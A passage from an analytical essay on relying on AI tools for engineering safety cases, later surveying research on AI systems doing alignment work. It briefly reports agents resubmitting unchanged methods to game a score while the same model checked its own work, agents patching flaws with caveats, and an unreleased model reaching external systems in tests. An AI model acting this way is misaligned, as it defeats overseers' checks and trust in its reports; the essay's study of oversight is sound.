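The comparison favours the independent arrangement because its result is for three people, while the machine-first result is for one. The same formulas give these results for equal numbers of people:

| | One person | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Machine first | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Independent, with the tool | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| People alone, with the common blind spot | 0.78 | 0.88 |
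| People alone, without the common blind spot | 0.85 | over 0.99 |

Independent work still beats machine-first work by about 15 points. But three people would score 0.88 with or without the tool, so the high score comes from the extra people. A company that replaces two of its three analysts with a tool should not expect to score 0.88.

For one person, the share of hazards found falls from 0.85 to 0.84 when the tool is added, even though adding its list to an engineer's finished list can't remove any hazards. This happens because the formula subtracts the common blind spot from the joint result but not from the engineer's 0.85. If it is subtracted from both, the tool raises the result from 0.78 to 0.84. If the blind spot is instead part of the 15% that the engineer misses anyway, the tool can help with only the remaining 3%, and the joint result is about 0.87. The tool's benefit is therefore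 between 2 and 7 percentage points, depending on an assumption that the paper does not settle.

The paper also contains a plain error. It puts the break-even point, the tool score at which machine-first work is as good as the engineer alone, at 0.74. Its own formula gives 0.84:

A = H × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − s × H) = 0.85 × 0.90 ÷ 0.914 = 0.84

At a tool score of 0.74, machine-first work would find 76% of the hazards. A project that used the published threshold could therefore approve an arrangement that finds 9 percentage points fewer hazards than working without the tool.

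The human-first result of 0.90 is too optimistic for a different reason. The formula leaves out time compression in the engineer's first analysis, although Siddique states that it applies there too. If the manager cuts that analysis from 40 hours to 24, the engineer's 0.85 falls to 0.51 and the final result to 0.67, no better than machine-first work. On these figures, human-first work is better than no tool only if the cut is less than about 8%, or three hours out of 40. This estimate is probably too harsh, because it assumes that engineers find hazards at a constant rate, when they usually find the most in the first hours.

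The machine-first formula also favours the tool by assuming that reviewers keep every correct item on the tool's list. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently did not use much of what it could offer.

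Despite these problems, the warning about machine-first work is reasonable. With a tool that finds 65% of hazards, the reviewer must keep at least 67% of their normal ability to match the engineer working alone. If each of the four mechanisms removed only 10% of the reviewer's remaining ability, the reviewer would keep 0.9⁴ = 66%, which is just too little. The effects can therefore be far weaker than Siddique assumes and still cancel the benefit of using the tool. The paper's ranking of the other arrangements is much less secure. Without a shared blind spot, for example, one person and a tool working independently would score 0.95 and beat the human-first arrangement.

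### Practical arrangements for a review

The simplest precaution is for engineers to do their own analysis before they see the tool's. Ziadeh and Knoche found that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first, and that forming their own view beforehand can lead to more accurate decisions. For the vessel, the engineers would hold their HAZOP and save the dated list before opening the tool's version. The tool's first run should also use the drawings without the engineers' list, so that it isn't limited to their way of dividing up the plant. A second run can use their list to look for gaps.

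Alberdi and colleagues warn that requiring people to record a judgement before they see a tool's output may not work and can add time pressure. Engineers who know that the tool will follow might write a quick list of obvious hazards and leave the rest to it. A project team can detect this by comparing the length and variety of engineers' first lists with those from before the tool was introduced.

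Searching for missing hazards and checking the listed ones should also be separate tasks. Checking has a clear end and visible progress, so it tends to take time away from the search. One engineer could check the tool's entries against the drawings while another, who has not seen the list, walks round the plant with an operator and asks what could burst the vessel. Two people who read the same list are less likely to help each other, much like Skitka's two-person crews, who watched the same screen.

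The person checking entries needs easy access to the evidence. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and explanations don't reliably prevent this. Liu and Gao cite research suggesting that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A link to the exact drawing or test record is therefore more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, though neither helps with a hazard that has no entry.

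Project teams can also test their reviewers with planted errors, much as they test a tool with seeded hazards. Airport security software does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. For a hazard list, the planted errors should include deleted entries. Someone outside the review has to record the changes and reverse them afterwards, so that no planted error ends up in the safety case.

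It is uncertain whether planted errors keep people alert. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers whose first three suggestions were all wrong did no better on later ones than workers whose first three were all right. The stronger reason to plant errors is to measure how well reviewers catch them. Suppose engineers working from the drawings alone find 17 of 20 known hazards, while comparable engineers who review a tool's list with those 20 deleted find 12 of them. The reviewers are then 12 ÷ 17 = 71% as effective at finding these hazards. That is slightly above the 67% needed in the earlier example, but with only 20 hazards the difference could easily be chance.

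Managers should set the hours for the hazard search before anyone runs the tool. Otherwise, a draft produced in minutes will seem like a reason to shorten the schedule. If the shorter analysis misses more hazards, the document won't show what is missing, so the next schedule may be shorter still. Any time saved on formatting can go to the search.

Finally, the project should record who first raised each hazard, and when. Siddique points out that two failure tables can look identical even though one contains an engineer's own thinking and the other only a tool's suggestions. For the vessel, part of the record might look like this:

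| Possible cause of overpressure | First raised by | Before or after seeing the tool's list | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling | Process engineer | Before | Kept |
| Cleaning fluid in the low point of the feed line | Operator | After | Kept; fitter confirmed the low point |
| Blocked vent line | Tool | Not applicable | Kept; engineer checked the drawing |
| Backflow from a drain line | Tool | Not applicable | Rejected; the vessel has no such line |

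The tool's entries also need to include the exact model version, as Tetteh and colleagues' rules require. If the finished record shows that the tool raised 58 of 60 hazards and people added two, the tool might be very good, but an assessor should still ask how long the people searched and what they were looking at.

### Qualifying the workflow

Tool qualification assesses the tool's output, but the experiments above show that the result also depends on how people use the tool. Siddique therefore proposes qualifying the whole workflow, and criticises current and draft standards for having no concept of different working arrangements. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes a similar point about medicine, where a diagnostic tool's value may depend on how its suggestions enter a doctor's reasoning.

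A qualification test would first specify who sees what, in which order, and for how many hours. Engineers alone, the tool alone, and engineers using the tool in the planned arrangement would then each analyse systems with known hazards. The project would approve the arrangement only if engineers using the tool found at least as many serious hazards as engineers alone. The trial with 50 physicians compared the same three conditions, and its results show why testing only the tool can mislead.

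The results should be broken down by type of hazard and, where possible, by reviewer. Alberdi and colleagues warn that a tool can help on average while making some people perform worse or increasing errors on rare and difficult cases. For the vessel, finding more pump failures would not make up for missing a deposit that disables both protection channels.

A workflow result also goes out of date when people's habits change. Siddique conjectures that the shadow is strong at first, weakens as engineers learn where the tool fails, and may return as they become complacent. If so, a test in the second month could show the arrangement at its best. The project should repeat the test after a year, even if the software has not changed.

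### Engineers who only review

An engineer who never starts an analysis from scratch may gradually lose the ability to do so. Nobody seems to have measured this in safety engineering, but there are reasons to expect it. Siddique argues that judgement develops when people make predictions and later learn how the system behaved. Someone who only approves a tool's predictions makes few of their own. Liu and Gao cite research in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling they understood a subject when they had learned the least.

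New engineers may be affected more than experienced ones, because they may never acquire the skills that experienced engineers could lose. This matters for the review because experience partly protected the radiologists, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI. If junior engineers spend their first five years approving lists, a company could eventually run out of people with enough experience to make the review useful.

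To prevent this, engineers can keep doing part of the work without the tool. At a plant with 20 sections, the team might choose four at random and do a full HAZOP on each unaided, with a junior engineer leading at least one. The team then compares its list of hazards with the tool's and discusses the differences. Junior engineers should also attend commissioning tests and incident investigations, where they can see which predictions were right.

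The unaided sections also show how much the company's engineers can currently find on their own, which the company should compare with results from earlier years. If the share they find unaided falls from 85% to 70%, the joint result in Siddique's human-first formula falls from 90% to 80%, but the gain from the tool rises from 5 points to 10. A manager who compares only this year's results with and without the tool would conclude that it had become twice as useful.

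## Deciding what to hand over

A project has to decide whether to accept one tool's output for one task, given a particular way of checking it. Whether AI can do safety analysis in general is too broad a question for an engineer to act on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that matter when deciding whether to hand it over, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can verify the result, whether anyone can undo its effects, and how much background knowledge the task needs.

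A more capable tool is not always safer to rely on. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that a narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests and a record of changes may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates an account through its graphical interface.

### Six conditions for handover

A project can reasonably accept an output without having a person redo or fully check the work if it meets all six conditions below. No single standard lists all six, and some are inferences from the experiments in earlier sections.

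| Condition | Origin |
|---|---|
| Checking the output costs less than producing it, or tests on comparable work have measured the tool's miss rate | Standards accept verification or qualification; the cost comparison and the measured miss rate are inferences |
| The check does not share the tool's blind spots | Standards and regulators ask for independent verification; applying this to shared training data is an inference |
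| Gaps in the output are visible | Inference |
| A change to the tool triggers a new test | Standards tie confidence in a tool to a version and a use; retesting a model after a change of prompt or input is an inference |
| Someone or something can catch an error before it causes harm | ISO 26262 rates the chance of detecting a tool's error; counting physical barriers is an inference |
| A competent, named person answers for the result | Law and regulators' guidance |

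The cost condition is there because handing work over saves no time if checking it takes as long as doing it. Tomašev and colleagues note that in high-consequence work, monitoring an AI can cost so much that using a person is cheaper.

Where no easy check exists, engineers can use a measured miss rate instead, but even a low rate needs interpreting. If a tool misses 5% of hazards, a reaction vessel has 40, and the misses are independent, the chance that the tool finds all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so its list will probably be incomplete. If four of the 40 could burst the vessel, the chance of missing at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. The engineers should compare these figures with what a human team misses, and look at the severe hazards separately.

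A check should use a different method or different information from the tool, because a check that misses the same errors adds little. A hand calculation can check a stress simulation, and someone who has cleaned the valves can check a hazard list. A second language model should count as an independent check only if tests show that it finds errors the first one misses.

Gaps in an automated analysis have to be visible because a miss rate gives the number of omissions to expect but not their location. A team can expose some gaps by leaving a blank where evidence is missing, or by stopping a calculation when a failure rate has no source. Both methods require an existing list of what should be there. When the analysis produces that list, as in a hazard search, the layout of the output can't show that an entry is missing.

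The fourth condition matters most for vendor-run models because, as Lee and colleagues point out, they can change without notice. Any change to the model, prompt or input format should suspend permission to rely on the tool until it passes a new test.

For the fifth condition, engineers should ask what would stop a wrong output from causing an accident. A pressure test can expose a wrong stress calculation before production starts, but a hazard wrongly marked "closed" may go unnoticed until the vessel bursts. Adding guards to the design can help. Bloomfield argues that they let engineers understand a system's safety with only limited knowledge of its components. A large enough relief valve would protect the vessel even against some causes of overpressure that nobody listed. However, someone has to calculate the required size, and that calculation then needs the most careful check.

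A named person must answer for the final result, partly because errors can pass along a chain of tools. If a drafted fault tree lacks a branch, every later tool can process its input correctly and the error can still reach the final safety case. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference", from research on organisations, for the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. A person who answers for the final result has a reason to question the whole chain, but also needs time to do so, which an engineer who signs 40 outputs a day probably doesn't have.

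If a task fails any of these conditions, the tool can still help, but people should do or fully check the work.

### The vessel's safety case, task by task

| Task | Available check | What could still go unnoticed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting the FMEA | A script compares every field with the engineers' spreadsheet | Very little, if the script covers every field | Hand over |
| Computing cut sets | A second program and a small tree solved by hand | A cause missing from the tree | Hand over the calculation; engineers approve the tree |
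| Simulating stress in the wall | Finer meshes, a hand estimate, and gauges during a pressure test | A load that nobody asked the tool to simulate | Hand over the runs; an engineer approves the inputs and judges the result |
| Searching for hazards | A separate search by people who know the site | Any hazard that both searches miss | Do not hand over; use the tool to add to a full human search |
| Drafting the argument | Comparison of each statement with its source | An unstated assumption or a missing objection | Hand over the first draft of finished analysis; engineers write new reasoning and check the text |
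| Accepting the remaining risk | None | A consideration that nobody weighed | Do not hand over |

Every row of the table, even the first two, applies only if each tool has a fixed version and each task has a named engineer.

The stress simulation is the hardest task to decide on. An agent can set up three meshes overnight and report how the stress changes between them, and engineers can check that report quickly. But the choice of loads depends on how the plant will run. If operators sometimes clean the vessel with steam, the wall also has to withstand the heat. A simulation of pressure alone would leave out the heat and still pass every numerical check.

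Hazard search does not meet several of the conditions for handing work over, and the published tests do not measure how much current models miss on real plants. Engineers should keep doing their own search even if the tool tests well, because better test results would not make the hazards it misses easier to find.

Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk is a different kind of task because no test set could contain the right answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a different type of valve in one channel would cut the frequency of overpressure from once in 270 years to once in 1,000, at a cost of £20,000. A program can calculate both figures, and a language model can suggest other precautions to compare. But the company has to decide whether the cost is out of proportion to the benefit, and defend that decision, because it affects other people's safety.

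### What the law leaves with people

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and others affected by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. In a prosecution under these duties, section 40 requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An employer could hardly prove this just by showing that a language model had not listed the hazard. Under section 37, a director or manager can also be guilty if the company's offence resulted from their consent, connivance or neglect.

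An employer keeps its duty when it hires someone else to do the work. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a chemical company after a flash fire badly burned a contractor's employee who was repairing a tank. The judges treated the repair as part of the company's undertaking. A court would probably treat a safety analysis by a software tool similarly. The tool's vendor may owe the company compensation under their contract, but the company would still be responsible for its plant.

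Rules on professional sign-off vary. Most engineering work in Britain does not legally need a licensed engineer's signature, but pressure systems are a partial exception. Under the Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000, the operator of a pressure vessel must have a written scheme for examining it and its protective devices, and a competent person must either draw up the scheme or certify that it is suitable. A tool could therefore draft the scheme, but a competent person would have to certify it.

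In the United States, state laws generally allow a professional engineer to seal only work that they did themselves or that others did under their "responsible charge", which means real direction and control. (Many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers.) An engineer who seals a generated calculation after a quick look could be breaking these rules. The rules predate language models, and it is unsettled how closely an engineer must direct and check a model's work to meet them.

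Legal responsibility gives the signatory a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help them find a missing hazard, so the other five conditions still have to hold.

### AI systems that do safety research on AI

The conditions are hardest to meet when AI systems do safety work on other AI systems. Much of this work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some researchers hope that AI agents will do a growing share of it, and eventually most of it.

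*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next. This produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The assessment could take the form of a safety case.

The researchers, from Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if none of the agents is scheming. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to test substitutes, such as its honesty in simulated situations. There are no clear criteria for judging how much these tests show about real use, and people's judgements may be systematically wrong. In most sciences later experiments correct such errors, but here the correction could come only after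 a dangerous system is in use.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that one shared flaw defeats all three, the chance is at least one in 20. Assuming independence here is the same error as leaving the shared cause out of the vessel's fault tree, though engineers can inspect a valve for deposits more easily than they can find an assumption that hundreds of experiments share.

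Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones those judges miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents with the same training may make the same errors, and they may produce far more research than people can read.

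### Clymer's conditions for passing the buck

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposed conditions for "passing the buck" to AI. He uses the phrase for the point at which AI agents do most of a company's AI software research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. A company can reach this point while people still formally approve each step, if they can no longer follow the work.

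Clymer compares passing the buck with continued human oversight, which has risks of its own because people make mistakes and leak secrets. He considers it the safer option if two conditions hold:

- Capability: the agents are better than the people they replace at everything the task requires.
- Trust: the agents are at least as trustworthy as those people, and will behave during the task as safely as they did in tests.

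A company could test the agents' capability by working with them for several months, or by leaving a year's research out of a model's training data and seeing whether the model reaches the same results. Clymer expects trust to be harder to establish than capability and offers four arguments that a company could combine. First, the agents may be well aligned and able to keep one another aligned. Second, automatic controls may stop the agents from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Third, agents under human supervision may already have studied the decision so thoroughly that further human research would add little. Fourth, the agents may have incentives to behave as safely as human staff do.

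The comparison with people is useful in engineering too, since a tool can improve on current practice without being perfect. But the standard is only relative, as Clymer acknowledges, and both options could be unacceptably dangerous. The vessel's operator has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, not merely that an analysis without the tool would have been worse.

Clymer expects the capability condition to be relatively easy to check by observing what agents do. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, that is too optimistic for safety research. People who can't reliably tell a good safety argument from a bad one can't reliably judge whether an agent produces good ones, and training the agent on their approval may teach it to be persuasive instead of correct.

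### Deferring on tasks that are hard to check

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt uses "full deference" to mean a situation in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors and managing risks, and people could no longer contain them if they turned out to be badly misaligned. He expects partial deference to come first, with people relying on AI for some tasks and keeping control of others. For example, if the systems are poor at strategy, people can keep making the strategic decisions.

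Greenblatt mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem and asks what else deference would need. The systems would have to try to do good work even where nobody can check it, and have sound judgement in areas with little feedback. He hopes that sufficiently good systems would improve the alignment and judgement of their successors, so the first ones would not have to be perfect. He is fairly confident that something like this is possible but unsure how hard it would be.

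Keeping each new generation trustworthy also takes effort, and Greenblatt compares this with the effort of making it more capable. If capability research takes 100 days of work and keeping the result trustworthy takes another 50, the extra effort is 50%. He thinks the real figure could be negligible or well over 100%. He guesses that with a good start and a lead of about a month over other risks, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the situation. No experiment supports this estimate yet.

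Greenblatt recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because stronger ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. He writes mainly about companies in a rush, and considers extra time for safety work much better than hurried deference. Ideally, he would make further progress depend on something like safety cases, but he thinks this is unlikely to happen. His argument for deference doesn't apply to the vessel, because its engineers can leave the plant shut until they understand it.

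### Automated research with and without a score

Two experiments from 2026 show how much the results of automated work depend on the task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. An agent could read the literature, propose a training method, run it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and receive a score.

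For each test, the score was based on the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the share of the gap closed on each test and takes the corresponding root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scores 0, but an ordinary average would give it 53%. The agents therefore couldn't make up for failing one test by doing well on the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one more test hidden from the agents.

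The top method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model on the hidden test. For seven of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts.

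In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, and the released version scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit, so the result may overstate how much safer the model would be in use.

This is good evidence for handing over the search for training methods once people have defined the problem and the tests. It does not show that agents can decide which behaviours to test. An untested dangerous behaviour does not affect the score, just as a hazard missing from the vessel's list does not affect its fault tree.

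The safeguards against cheating also do not meet the independence condition. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspected cases and also approved the code before each run, so the same model did the research and checked it. The 2.4% therefore excludes any cheating that this arrangement missed.

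Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power to answer each one. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, grading them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

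The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They drew broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors made later, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A safety case can go wrong in the same way if someone answers the objection about the sticky deposit with a sentence on the limits of the analysis, because finding a flaw helps only if someone is willing and able to start again.

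Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. Newer models may do better, so the results don't justify ruling out such work permanently.

The two experiments most likely had different results because one task had a quick, reliable score and the other required judgement about what was worth doing. The agents' software and the standard of success also differed, but both experiments mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model does not explain the contrast. Good results on scored tasks are therefore weak evidence for handing over open-ended ones.

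### Whether anyone can delegate the thinking

Some critics argue that a safety case is valuable mainly because of the thinking it requires. Khlaaf and Guerra say this about nuclear licensing, and Graydon and Lehman say it about aircraft. Bloomfield connects the argument to a principle of British nuclear regulation, that an operator uses a safety case to show that it understands its hazards. On this view, even a perfect document from a tool would be inadequate if nobody at the plant could explain it, because staff have to act on what they know when the cooling fails.

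Bloomfield nevertheless expects that engineers will one day have to justify *not* using AI. British law already gives a reason to expect this, because it requires companies to take reasonably practicable precautions. If a tool could find hazards that people miss, and its output took only a few hours to review, using it would be such a precaution. A company that had an accident without having used the tool might struggle to justify the omission.

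These positions conflict less than they seem to. The legal argument supports giving engineers a tool, not replacing them, and it could apply long before any tool is good enough to do their work alone. Bloomfield himself suggests separating document production from the understanding that matters, and studying how automation affects each. For the vessel, the engineers could let a tool assemble the test records and then explain to a colleague, without looking at the draft, why the two channels are independent. The project has handed over too much if they can't give that explanation.

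The critics' case would be weaker if experiments showed that engineers who start from a tool's draft understand their plant as well as those who do the analysis themselves. Until someone runs such experiments, project teams have good reason to leave the reasoning to people and hand over the supporting work.

### Handing over in stages

A project doesn't have to move from full human work to handover in one step. Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation", which means widening what a system may do only where evidence supports limits on its authority, detection of failures, safe recovery and human control. They present this as a rule of thumb, not a certified method. For engineering tools, the stages could be:

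| Stage | Use of the tool | Evidence for moving forward | Trigger for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | It runs on past projects, and nobody relies on the output | It misses no more serious items than a second human team does | Not applicable |
| Addition | It adds to complete human work | Its additions justify the review time, and people's own work stays as thorough | Engineers' first lists become shorter |
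| Sampling | It does the work, and engineers redo a random sample | Errors stay below a limit set in advance | A serious error, or a change to the tool or its input |
| Handover | Its output stands after an automatic check | The check catches planted errors of every known type | An error that passes the check, or a change to the tool, its input or the check |

Tasks can stop at different stages. Formatting could reach handover within a week, while the hazard search should stay at the addition stage.

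Sampling saves time, but it can be slow to reveal that a tool has become worse. Suppose a silent update raises the error rate to 10%, and engineers fully check one output in five. They find an error in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of all outputs. On average, they find the first one after 50 outputs, by which time five are wrong, four of them unnoticed. Moving back to fuller checking therefore also means rechecking every output since the last successful test, which is possible only if the project has recorded which outputs came from the tool.

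OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The same steps make sense for any tool, because a failure in use shows that the original test was incomplete as well as that the tool was wrong.

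In August 2026 OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company first wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests. The hold shows that a developer can require evidence before going ahead, but in this case OpenAI both wanted the run and set the conditions for it.

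A plant operator should separate those roles. The engineers can write down the limits and triggers before the tool's first use, when nobody yet depends on the time it saves. Someone who isn't responsible for the schedule should then have the authority to return a task to people. The company also needs to keep staff who can still do that task without the tool.
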